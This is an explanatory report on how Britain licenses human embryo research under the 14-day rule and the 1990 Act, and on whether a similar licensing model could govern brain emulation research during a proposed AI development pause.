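# Licensing human embryo research in Britain: the 14-day rule and whether the model could govern brain emulation

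## Background: early embryos, the British regulator and brain emulation

In Britain, scientists may experiment on living human embryos only under a licence that covers one named project, and they may not keep any embryo in the laboratory past 14 days. These rules come from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the 1990 Act), which has been in use for more than three decades. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the public body that issues the licences, calls the Act the first law of its kind in the world.

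Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a particular brain's activity in a computer model built from measurements of that brain. Like embryo research, it begins with work that hardly anyone objects to and leads by small steps towards something many people would want to control. Britain's experience with embryo research may help show whether a licensing body with fixed limits could govern emulation too. That question would become more pressing if governments agreed to halt advanced AI development, since some supporters of a halt would like emulation research to continue in the meantime.

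### The first 28 days of a human embryo

| Days after fertilisation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sperm fertilises an egg. |
| 1–4 | The fertilised egg divides repeatedly and forms a compact cluster of cells, the morula. |
| 5–6 | The cluster becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a clump of cells inside it. |
| 6–7 | Implantation begins: the blastocyst attaches to the lining of the uterus and burrows in. |
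| 14–15 | The primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's main axis. |
| About 22 | The heart, still a simple tube, starts to beat. Folds of tissue along the back begin to join into the neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord will grow. |
| About 28 | The neural tube has closed. |

Some scientists would like to extend the 14-day limit to 28 days. Doctors date a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, which adds about two weeks to the embryo's age, so a woman whose embryo is 28 days old is roughly six weeks pregnant.

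Much of an embryo's development in the first fortnight prepares for the body's formation. The outer layer of the blastocyst forms much of the placenta, and only some of the inner cells become what embryologists call the embryo proper, the part that develops into the body, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent British ethics body. The primitive streak marks the start of gastrulation, in which a single sheet of cells rearranges itself into three layers that later form different organs. Researchers think that some congenital defects start with errors during this process.

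Embryologists have far less direct evidence about the third and fourth weeks than about the first. Fertility clinics routinely keep embryos alive for up to a week, but the Nuffield Council found no published study of a human embryo grown beyond day 14, even from countries whose laws might allow one. Knowledge of the later days comes mostly from old tissue collections, miscarriages and terminations, animals, and lately embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate part or all of an embryo. The most important collection, the Carnegie Collection, dates from the late 1800s, and embryologists still use the 23 stages based on it to describe the first eight weeks. The table's later dates are therefore averages drawn largely from preserved specimens.

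### Where research embryos come from

Almost every embryo used in British research was originally created for fertility treatment. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces more embryos than a couple will use, and patients who have finished treatment may donate the rest to research. Researchers may also create embryos for an experiment from donated eggs and sperm, but they need a specific licence and must show an exceptional need that surplus embryos cannot meet. A review that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics commissioned found three published British studies that used embryos created for research and 121 that used donated embryos.

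Embryo donations to research fell from a peak of about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, according to an estimate from HFEA data that the Council cites. The same estimate puts the total between 1990 and 2019 at more than 108,000. One suggested reason for the fall is that some scientists moved to stem cells. Another is that the law requires patients to consent to a specific, named project, so a laboratory needs a partner clinic to recruit donors. Twelve clinics, about a tenth of the total, currently do this. The Council heard that an intensive laboratory might use around 300 embryos a year, and that a significant proportion may not survive freezing and thawing. At that rate, the 2019 donations would have supplied about two such laboratories. The number of published studies has nevertheless risen steadily, and the Council has not found a clear explanation.

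Most of the studies concern infertility, the detection of genetic and chromosomal faults before implantation, or how embryos develop. Embryo research helped make it possible to freeze and thaw embryos safely and to test them for inherited disorders before transfer. It also contributed to the injection of a single sperm into an egg, now the most widely used IVF treatment worldwide. Mitochondrial donation is a technique for women who carry faults in the small part of their DNA that lies outside the cell nucleus. Researchers created embryos with donor eggs specifically to test it, and in July 2025 the clinical trial team announced the birth of eight children apparently free of mitochondrial disease. Of the 121 studies, 22 did more basic work on improving research methods, and some of these compared human and animal embryos.

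### The HFEA and the 14-day rule

The HFEA licenses Britain's fertility clinics, 107 of them in 2024/25, and every project that uses live human embryos, of which there were 18 in late 2025. Parliament created it through the 1990 Act and has updated that Act only once, in 2008. The regulator's guiding principle is that the embryo has a "special status" because of what it could become, which sets it apart from other human tissue but does not rule out research on it. The 14-day rule goes back to the Warnock Committee, a government inquiry of the 1980s. It forbids anyone to keep or use a human embryo in the laboratory once the primitive streak has appeared or 14 days have passed since the process of creating it began, whichever comes first. Breaking it is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. The rule is a bright-line limit, meaning that people can establish a breach by counting or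 observing, without weighing reasons. An inspector needs the date and perhaps a microscope, and does not have to judge what an embryo can feel or how valuable an experiment is.

### What brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure, closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which might write convincingly in that person's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would most likely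 make one up. An emulation of the same person would find the memory or report that it was missing.

Making a brain emulation takes three steps: scanning the brain, reconstructing its wiring, and running the result. With present methods the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can show synapses, the junctions between neurons. It also shows which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly don't show. Software then traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as fusing two cells into one or cutting a branch short. The product is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections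 between them.

To run the map, modellers give every neuron an equation and every synapse a strength, and much of the guesswork is in these choices. An article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), explains the best-known case, a model of the fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each model neuron collects current, leaks some of it, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. The modellers took the wiring from the connectome and set each synapse's strength from the number of contacts between the two cells. They used machine-learning predictions based on the images to determine whether each synapse excites or inhibits. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

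The model is crude, but it can be tested. When the modellers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly also extends its proboscis when it meets a sweet drop. In living flies, the team then used light to activate the cells identified with the model. Some of the predictions held and some failed.

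A connectome also does not directly show how strong the signal at a synapse is, or how the synapse changes when the animal learns. In principle, recordings from the living brain could supply the signal strengths, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The lack of information about learning may matter more. Most current models have fixed connections, so they cannot form memories. According to a 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, such a model of a person might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

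### How far the field has got

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, as The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts. In 2024 a large consortium completed a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The largest map by number of neurons is now that of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September 2026. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, or a whole human brain, which has 86 billion. The best mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully checked 104 by the time of the 2025 survey.

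Simulations have grown much larger than the maps, which makes headlines easy to misread. In 2024 a team ran 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120 of real speed. No human connectome exists, so the wiring cannot have come from anyone's brain. A more detailed model on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku covers a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its builders drew on databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse rather than a particular one. Both models are simulations under the definition above.

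Brain emulation has come closest to success with the fruit fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body that walks, grooms and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain model was based on Shiu's and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body, so the claim rests largely on the company's word. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

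Others in the field expect to wait longer. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, gives optimistic dates of the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, and he would not be surprised if the human one took 20 to 50 years longer. He argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars.

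### Why an AI pause raises the question

An AI pause is a proposed halt, by law or treaty, on developing more capable general AI systems. One of its main advocates is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. Some advocates want a pause partly to allow time for emulation. In the forum discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one participant says that MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, believe people at their present level of ability should not be trying to make powerful AI safe. In this view, people should first enhance human minds, for instance by "uploading" (emulating a person), and leave the problem to the cleverer people who result. An emulated person would also begin with human values, which nobody knows how to give reliably to an AI. The 2026 memo is much more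 doubtful about emulation. It puts the cost of running one human emulation at around $40,000 an hour and concludes that AI would outclass emulations at almost any task, so they could matter only if a moratorium held AI back long enough. It gives a rough estimate of 1 per cent for the chance that emulations would be useful and the world would also agree on a moratorium.

Continuing the research during a pause would need a rule that separates permitted from forbidden work, because the knowledge that leads to an emulation could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that long before anyone can emulate a whole person, researchers will be able to emulate parts of what makes human brains powerful, and AI developers will use them. On this view the work does harm until it completely succeeds, which it probably won't. A commenter on the essay agreed about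 projects that aim at whole emulations but defended mapping connectomes, arguing that it would reveal little about how brains learn that smaller studies had not already found, and might help explain human drives such as compassion. So even people who fear advanced AI disagree about where the dangerous work begins.

A pause agreement would have to settle the point, since it must, in the words of MIRI's *Summary* (2026), "clearly specify which activities are permitted and prohibited". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, relies heavily on limiting computing power. It would ban the largest AI training runs and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips outside monitored facilities. The memo estimates that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000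 such chips, so inspectors would notice the preparations. But an insect-sized nervous system runs on a single processor. An accurate model of one human neuron might too, and that is the sort of partial result the essay warns about. The draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, but someone would still have to decide which brain research counts as dangerous.

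## How the 14-day limit was chosen and made law

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby, the British government asked sixteen people to advise it on human fertilisation and embryology. The chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher who ran a Cambridge college. The other members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, and they relied on a fellow member, the embryologist Anne McLaren, to explain how an embryo develops day by day. In *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, which a British fertility and genetics charity published on BioNews, Warnock said that opponents of research would not have trusted a committee chaired by a doctor or scientist.

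In its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the Warnock Committee declined to say when life begins, although public worry about embryos often took the form of that question. Its members argued that the question looks factual, but that any answer mixes facts with moral judgements. They asked instead how people ought to treat a human embryo. They agreed that it deserved some protection in law, though less than a child does, and that nobody should use human embryos for work that could be done with animals or other material. Most of them concluded that research could continue under licence, so they had to say when research on an embryo must stop.

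### The stopping points on offer

The organisations that gave evidence proposed limits from the moment of fertilisation to the fourth week and beyond.

| Stopping point | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation, so no research at all | 0 | People who give an embryo the same status as a child because of what it could become |
| Start of implantation | 6 | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
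| End of implantation | 11–13 | The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians, among others |
| A fixed number of days | 14 | The British Medical Association |
| First steps towards a nervous system | 17 | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22–23 | People who think that research wrongs an embryo only if it can feel pain |
| Nervous system begins to work | Unknown in 1984, but later | Others who take the same view of pain |

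Some of those who cared about pain wanted to subtract a few days for safety. Another group held that only persons deserve respect and that an embryo is just a collection of cells. On that view, there is no reason to protect embryos or to want a limit.

The members found no biological basis for choosing one stage as the limit. Development is continuous, they wrote, and no stage is more important than another, because each has to go right before the next can happen. They still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

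The committee chose the primitive streak as its marker because the development of an individual begins there. This is also the latest stage at which an embryo can become identical twins, which happens when it forms two streaks. Before then, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one person, two or none. Most authorities dated the streak to about day 15, and the committee recommended 14 days in order to stop a little earlier. This also roughly suited those who had wanted the limit set at the end of implantation.

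The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a 1979 report for the American government, which never became law there. The limit did not restrict research at the time. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days.

The 1984 report sets out its reasoning about the primitive streak in a single paragraph, as a response to the objection that every embryo is a potential human being. The possibility of twins shows that an early embryo is not yet one particular individual, but not that it lacks potential, and an embryo that might become two people arguably has more. The argument works better as the defence of a compromise, which is how the Nuffield Council reads it. On that reading, the committee's members did not claim that an embryo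 suddenly acquires moral status on day 14, and they wanted some research to go ahead while recognising how strongly people disagreed about it.

### The members who disagreed

Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, would have banned all experiments on embryos. They accepted that science cannot show when a person begins, and based their case on potential, arguing that an embryo will become a person in the right surroundings, while a sperm or an egg by itself never will in any surroundings. They concluded that it is wrong to create an embryo and then deliberately destroy it. They would have let doctors freeze surplus embryos or allow them to die.

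Most of their colleagues replied that infertility treatment could not have advanced without such research. The three dissenters pointed to heart transplants. The first patients died, but surgeons always operated in the hope that the patient would live, and they improved by trying. The dissenters said fertility doctors could make progress in the same way, with help from animal research.

The three also predicted that if the law allowed research on surplus embryos, doctors would collect more eggs than they needed, and "spare" would become a euphemism. Researchers would then press for permission to create embryos, and the limits on time and purpose would gradually weaken. This has only partly happened. The count of published studies shows that British researchers have very rarely created embryos for experiments, and the 14-day limit has stood since 1990, though there is now pressure to extend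 it.

Four other members, among them the barrister Scott Baker and the theologian A. O. Dyson, accepted research on surplus embryos but opposed creating embryos for research. They thought it inconsistent to grant embryos a special status and then create one with no chance of being born. They drew on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an act may be acceptable as the by-product of a good aim even if it would be wrong when chosen for its own sake. Surplus embryos are a by-product of treating a couple, so the doctrine could justify their existence but not the creation of embryos for experiments.

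Members on the other side saw no difference for the embryo, since nobody was going to transfer either kind to a woman. They also argued that scientists cannot study fertilisation without sometimes producing an embryo, and that surplus embryos tend to be of poorer quality because clinics keep the best ones for their patients.

The committee divided thirteen to three in favour of allowing embryo research, and no member wrote a dissent about the choice of 14 days. It divided only nine to seven in favour of allowing research on embryos created for the purpose. All the members agreed that this second question was too important to leave to a licensing body and that Parliament should decide it.

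### The case for a limit people can count

In a 2017 article, Warnock explained why the committee had preferred a number to a stage of development. If the law had forbidden research only after some biological event, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was growing unusually slowly. The court would have needed expert witnesses, and every case would have become a separate scientific inquiry. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and everyone can keep records and examine them.

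A fixed number of days also has political advantages. People who disagree about why embryos matter can still agree on a limit. At day 14 an embryo has no nervous system, which satisfies those who worry about pain, and it has only just finished implanting. Supporters of research can also promise the public a definite limit. Warnock told BioNews that the fixed number of days was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament.

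Warnock also believed that a numerical limit would be hard to erode, and wrote that a slippery slope needs "a fixed and invariable obstacle". Opponents argued that scientists would soon ignore any limit, as they thought doctors had done with late abortions. Warnock replied that the comparison was weak, because a doctor can justify a late abortion by a patient's urgent need, but a scientist has no equivalent reason for keeping an embryo a few days longer.

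On the other hand, days are only a stand-in for what people care about. Embryos grow at different speeds, so a single date will stop some of them earlier in their development than others. People also tend to forget why a number was chosen, and after years of living with the 14-day rule they may come to think that something morally momentous happens on the fifteenth day, which the committee never claimed. A date can also stay in force after the knowledge behind it has changed, whereas a regulator judging each project could take account of new findings, though the public would have to trust its judgement each time.

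Warnock conceded that calling the 14-day limit arbitrary was "partly justified". The committee had not chosen the number at random, she wrote, but it might have picked a slightly different one. The evidence supports her, since respectable bodies proposed limits between the end of implantation and day 17, and nothing in the biology makes research acceptable on day 14 but not on day 15.

The arbitrariness of the 14-day limit matters less than critics suggest if the purpose of a limit is to be clear. *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of reproductive technologies, quotes the law professor Henry Greely, who argued in 2016 that people have to draw lines in human development precisely because it is seamless. But the arbitrariness does weaken one defence of the rule, because its supporters cannot tell someone who wants 16 days that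 day 16 is wrong in a way that day 14 is not. The better reply is that any number would be open to the same challenge, and that this one is already in place.

### Powell's bill to ban research

The government published the Warnock report in July 1984 but did not legislate at once. In December, Enoch Powell, the MP for South Down in Northern Ireland, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It was a private member's bill, put forward by an individual MP rather than by the government. The Commons debated it on 15 February 1985. That morning MPs presented petitions against embryo research, and one MP put the total at two million signatures, collected in less than two months.

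Powell's bill would have made it illegal to create or possess a human embryo outside the body except to enable a named woman to bear a child. Two doctors would have applied to the Secretary of State, whose permission would have been required. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), the official record of the debate, shows that Powell had wanted a single-clause bill but found it impossible. He said Parliament could not forbid something without also providing a way to enforce the ban, and added that supporters of licensed research would need similar means of enforcement. A ban on research would have required permits and records, much as the Warnock scheme did, because fertility clinics would still have had embryos.

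He admitted that the research might produce useful knowledge, but he felt a deep revulsion at destroying, for the sake of knowledge, something whose only purpose was to become a human life, and he thought that most people shared it. His moral argument was unusual because it did not rely on religion or on a claim to know when a human being begins, a question he thought unanswerable. He also objected to the proposed licensing body, because Parliament would be handing over its judgement to a group of experts who would decide "from case to case" whether to permit something he found repugnant.

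Opponents of a ban said it would take away the hopes of families with inherited diseases, and stressed that nobody on their side wanted unlicensed research. Powell won by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that he had probably destroyed whatever chance the Warnock compromise had of becoming law.

That judgement proved wrong, largely because private members' bills get very little time. By May, Powell needed the government to give his bill more. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) explained that he was unlikely to get it because ministers were not united behind him, most of the Cabinet having abstained in February. Patients and others had meanwhile begun to petition against the bill, and it never completed its stages. In October 1986 another MP, Ken Hargreaves, asked the Commons to consider a ban. According to Hansard, he complained that a minority's tactics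 had defeated the will of a large majority.

### Five years of voluntary licensing

The committee had called a statutory licensing body its most urgent recommendation, but Britain still had none in 1985. That year the Medical Research Council, which funds much of the country's medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority under Dame Mary Donaldson. The authority, later called the Interim Licensing Authority, set ethical guidelines and approved research projects in advance.

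It had no legal power. Hansard records the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, telling the Commons in April 1990 that Britain had no law on embryo research. He said a scientist could legally try to clone a person or create a human-animal hybrid, and that scientists refrained because they chose to follow the guidelines.

Virginia Bottomley, the health minister who closed the debate, told MPs that the government knew of no embryo research in Britain without the authority's prior approval. She supported research, and her statement does not show that the government had looked for breaches. But few laboratories did this work, and they had to publish their results to get credit for them, so one that repeatedly broke the rules would have struggled to hide it. The authority's five years also gave supporters of research a working example of the system they wanted, which they had lacked in 1985.

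Over the same five years, scientists and patients argued for embryo research. The Royal Society and the medical colleges told MPs that it would help doctors treat infertility, explain miscarriages and detect inherited disease. Infertile couples wrote to their MPs, as did the mother of a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. She pointed out that under a ban a woman could still abort an affected foetus months into pregnancy, but doctors could not do the research that might let her avoid an affected pregnancy.

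Her example was topical because doctors working with Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital in London had begun to test embryos for sex, so that couples at risk of passing on a disease that affects only boys could have girls. Ann Winterton, an MP who opposed research, replied that the bill would let clinics go on offering such tests even if Parliament banned experiments. Clarke accepted this, but understood Winston to be saying that he could never have developed the test without the experiments. Scientists disagreed about how much they could have achieved with animal studies and other methods, and nobody in the debate could prove what would have happened.

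### The votes of 1990

Ministers decided to stay neutral on whether research should continue and to let members vote by conscience. They introduced the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill in the House of Lords with two alternative versions of one clause, only one of which allowed the new authority to license research on embryos. The Lords voted for the version that allowed research.

Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, gave the Commons the same choice by putting down amendments that would remove research from the bill. MPs debated them on 23 April 1990. Both sides had lobbied hard. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990), every MP had received a plastic model of a foetus in the post that day, and one member complained that the secretaries who opened the boxes included women who had recently miscarried.

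Clarke told MPs that he could not see an early embryo as a person whom the criminal law must protect. He said that it was tiny and might become more than one individual, and that many embryos perish naturally at that stage. The MP David Alton, who wanted a ban, asked whether he meant that a person exists after two weeks. Clarke said that he certainly did not. He said that a human being develops gradually and that the primitive streak was "a logical point beyond which it would be unwise to engage in research". Like the Warnock Committee, he treated the limit as a sensible place to stop research, not as the start of personhood.

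MPs rejected the ban by 364 votes to 193. Howe voted against his own amendment. The Commons then approved the clause that allowed licensed research by 362 to 189, and the bill became law that November.

Much of the swing from a majority of 172 for a ban in 1985 to a majority of 171 against one in 1990 came from higher attendance. Only 304 MPs voted on Powell's bill, which came up on a Friday, when many are in their constituencies, and 557 voted in 1990. Votes for a ban fell by 45, while votes against one rose by nearly 300. A general election in 1987 had also brought in new members. But some MPs did change sides. The voting lists show that John Major, Douglas Hurd and Paddy Ashdown all supported Powell's bill in 1985 and opposed the ban in 1990.

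Warnock's belief that the 14-day limit got the bill passed is plausible but hard to test. Ministers and other supporters often mentioned the limit, along with strict licensing. In the decisive vote, though, MPs chose only between licensed research and none, so the result cannot show how many would have accepted research under a limit other than a fixed number of days.

### What section 3 forbids

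The limit is in section 3 of the 1990 Act, which forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo without a licence, apart from some arrangements for fertility treatment. Under subsection (3), a licence "cannot authorise" keeping or using an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". A scientist who carries on after that point is therefore working without permission and cannot get it.

So far this limit is based on a stage of development, the kind Warnock thought unworkable. Subsection (4) then provides that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than the end of 14 days. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, meaning that the law treats something as true whether or not it is. If an embryo develops slowly and has no streak on day 15, the law still treats the streak as present, so slow development is not a defence.

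Section 3 does not contain the phrase "whichever comes first", but the words "not later than" in subsection (4) have that effect. An embryo that forms its primitive streak on day 13 reaches its limit that day, while a streak that forms late does not extend the limit beyond 14 days.

Parliament has changed when the 14 days begin once. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* as first passed, they began on the day "when the gametes are mixed", meaning the eggs and sperm. Under the present text, they begin on the day when "the process of creating the embryo began", which also covers embryos made in other ways.

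The subsection excludes any time the embryo spends in storage from the 14-day count. Frozen embryos do not develop, so one stored for ten years is biologically no older than on the day it was frozen. Without this exception, researchers could hardly use donated embryos, because many have spent years in storage.

### Counting the days

Suppose a clinic mixes eggs and sperm on Monday 2 March 2026. Embryologists call this day 0, but the law counts 14 days "beginning with" that day, so 2 March is the first day of the legal period. If nobody freezes the embryo, the last day is 15 March, which embryologists call day 13. A researcher who kept the embryo growing until the laboratory's day 14 would break the law.

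If the clinic freezes the embryo on 7 March, which is day 5, and the couple donate it to research, a laboratory could thaw it on 7 September and begin to culture it. The six months in the freezer do not count towards the 14 days.

| Date | Event | Embryologists' day | Day of the legal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Eggs and sperm mixed | 0 | 1 |
| 7 March | Embryo frozen | 5 | 6 |
| 7 September | Embryo thawed | 5 | 6, resumed |
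| 8 September | Culture continues | 6 | 7 |
| 15 September | Last lawful day | 13 | 14 |
| 16 September | Keeping the embryo is unlawful | 14 | – |

The laboratory must end the experiment by 15 September at the latest, and sooner if the streak appears. The exact deadline is uncertain because section 3 contains no rule for parts of a day. If the clinic froze the embryo at six in the evening and the laboratory thawed it at nine in the morning, the embryo spent nine hours less in storage than the dates suggest. Counted by the hour, its 14 days would run out at three in the afternoon on 15 September. A cautious laboratory would avoid this uncertainty, which is a day at most, by counting the days of freezing and thawing as two full days and finishing by the end of 14 September.

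### What Parliament fixed and what it left to the regulator

The HFEA cannot relax the limit, however good a proposed experiment is, because section 3 restricts what a licence can authorise. If the Authority issued a licence for 16 days, keeping an embryo for the extra two days would still be unlawful. Ministers can make regulations under the same section, but only to prohibit keeping or using embryos in further circumstances. Parliament would have to pass another Act to extend the limit.

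This was deliberate, and it partly answers Powell's fear that MPs would surrender a moral question to a committee. In the Act, MPs kept the decision on how long an embryo may live in a laboratory and delegated the judgement of particular experiments. The arrangement also makes the limit hard to change. Warnock wrote that moving it would probably take another inquiry as elaborate as her own, and she feared that reopening the subject could lose everything won since 1990.

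The HFEA has a good deal of discretion within the limit. It judges whether a project seems necessary or desirable for one of the purposes the Act lists. It can attach conditions to a licence, and vary, suspend or revoke it. Fourteen days is a maximum, so nobody is entitled to all of it, and researchers who need embryos for only six days must justify those six.

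## How a research project gets a licence

Before anyone in Britain may experiment on a live human embryo, the HFEA must agree that the project serves a purpose Parliament has approved and cannot succeed without embryos. Applicants must also satisfy an ethics committee, recruit donors through fertility clinics and allow inspectors into their laboratories. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months, and a research licence lasts at most three years.

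### What the applicant has to prove

The legal tests are in Schedule 2 of the 1990 Act, and the first concerns the purpose of the work. The HFEA may license an activity only if it considers it "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight purposes, which it lists for scientists in HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*. The research must aim to:

- increase knowledge about serious diseases and other serious medical conditions
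- develop treatments for them
- increase knowledge about the causes of congenital diseases
- improve the treatment of infertility
- increase knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- develop better contraception
- develop ways to detect faulty genes, chromosomes or mitochondria in embryos before implantation
- increase knowledge about how embryos develop

Parliament added the purposes concerning serious disease and embryo development in 2001, mainly so that scientists could work on stem cells.

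The purpose test excludes very little serious science. Almost any careful study of an embryo adds to knowledge of how embryos develop, which is one of the listed purposes, and the research need only be desirable for that purpose. A company that wanted to test cosmetics on embryos, however, would struggle to find a purpose on the list.

The second test is stricter. The Act requires the HFEA to be satisfied that using embryos is "necessary", not just "desirable", so an applicant must explain why mice, stem cells or some other material could not answer the research question. HFEA inspectors work to the principle that embryo research should happen only where there is "no viable alternative to the use of embryos", a view the Warnock Committee had also taken. A project that passes the test now could fail it in ten years if researchers find a good substitute.

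Under these two tests, the HFEA decides whether the project's aim is on the list, whether the work would serve that aim, and whether the scientists need to use embryos, and as many as they propose. It does not have to weigh the value of the knowledge against the embryos used, by deciding, for instance, whether a small advance in contraception justifies using 50 of them. Parliament had already weighed embryos against knowledge when it wrote the list, though a person who thinks embryos matter a great deal might find the tests too lenient.

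### Ethics approval, donors and the person in charge

An applicant first sends the HFEA an enquiry form describing the project. The HFEA then assigns an inspector to advise on the requirements, according to *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*, the government's guide for applicants. Staff can therefore point out a weak case before the formal application, and a scientist who gives up at this stage will not appear in any record of refusals.

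The applicant next needs approval from a research ethics committee, an independent panel that reviews studies to protect the people who take part. This is normally a National Health Service committee, but under HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024), a laboratory outside the health service may use another independent committee that meets national standards. The ethics committee and the HFEA both examine the leaflets and consent forms that donors will see.

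The donors are usually patients at a partner clinic. Before they consent, staff must explain the project in plain terms and offer them counselling. The clinic must also provide someone not directly involved in their treatment to discuss donation with them, and it may pay them only if the HFEA has authorised the payment. Without these precautions, a patient might agree to donate to please the doctor on whom her treatment depends. A laboratory may still not use the donated embryos, and HFEA advisers have noted that clinics and researchers need to work together more closely to ensure that donated embryos are used.

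Every project also needs a Person Responsible, usually the scientist who leads it. This person has a legal duty to ensure that the laboratory's staff and practices are suitable and that everyone follows the conditions of the licence. They must have relevant qualifications and practical experience, and must complete a self-assessment on the law before the HFEA will accept the appointment. The licence also names a second person, the licence holder, but the Person Responsible supervises the work. Giving one person this duty makes it harder for an institution to spread the blame when something goes wrong.

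### The application, the reviewers and the first inspection

The applicant submits the application through an online portal, along with a floor plan of the laboratory, proof of ethics approval, the donors' information and consent forms, and a completed self-assessment questionnaire. The HFEA will not normally consider an incomplete application.

The fee is £500 for a small project and £750 if the scientists intend to derive stem cells from embryos or use cell nuclear replacement, the technique behind cloning. Renewals cost the same, according to the price list from HFEA (2022). These appear to be the current fees, since the HFEA's guide for applicants gives the same range, and when HFEA (2026) wrote to clinics about the April 2026 increases, it mentioned only the charges for fertility treatment.

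The four-month target applies only once the HFEA has all the information it needs, so it excludes the time an applicant spends finding a partner clinic or waiting for an ethics committee. The Licence Committee considers applications every other month, so an applicant who just misses one meeting will wait about two months for the next.

Outside experts then review the application. The HFEA asks them whether the project falls within the Act, whether it needs human embryos to achieve its aims, and whether it needs the number and types of embryos requested. Using too many embryos wastes the extra ones, but using too few may waste them all, because the results could be due to chance. Reviewers also have to consider how many embryos will survive thawing and be healthy enough to study.

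If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory to look at the equipment, meet the team and go through the planned procedures. This lets them deal with problems before any embryos arrive. Their report goes to the Licence Committee with the reviews and the application. Inspectors return after the HFEA has granted a licence.

Each set of premises needs its own licence. The University of Cambridge holds two licences for a single project because the team works in two buildings, according to the papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). A scientist who wants to extend a project's purposes needs fresh ethics approval and must apply to vary the licence.

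### Who decides

The health secretary appoints the members of the HFEA, and most of them must be lay people. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the regulator's rules of procedure, defines a lay member as someone who has never been a registered doctor, has never worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, and has had no direct part in commissioning or funding research that uses them. A lawyer, a priest or a physicist could qualify. Under the Act, the chair must also be a lay member. Eight of the twelve members who attended the HFEA's meeting in May 2026 were lay. If professionals outnumber lay members at a meeting, the chair can refuse to hold a vote.

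The members delegate licensing to smaller groups. The Licence Committee, made up of HFEA members and anyone else the HFEA thinks necessary, handles complex or controversial cases. Its chair, Graham James, welcomed three new members after the HFEA agreed to enlarge the committee (HFEA, *Minutes of Authority meeting*, 2025). Routine decisions, including some research renewals, go to the Executive Licensing Panel, which consists of HFEA staff. In May 2026, the panel renewed one research project for three years.

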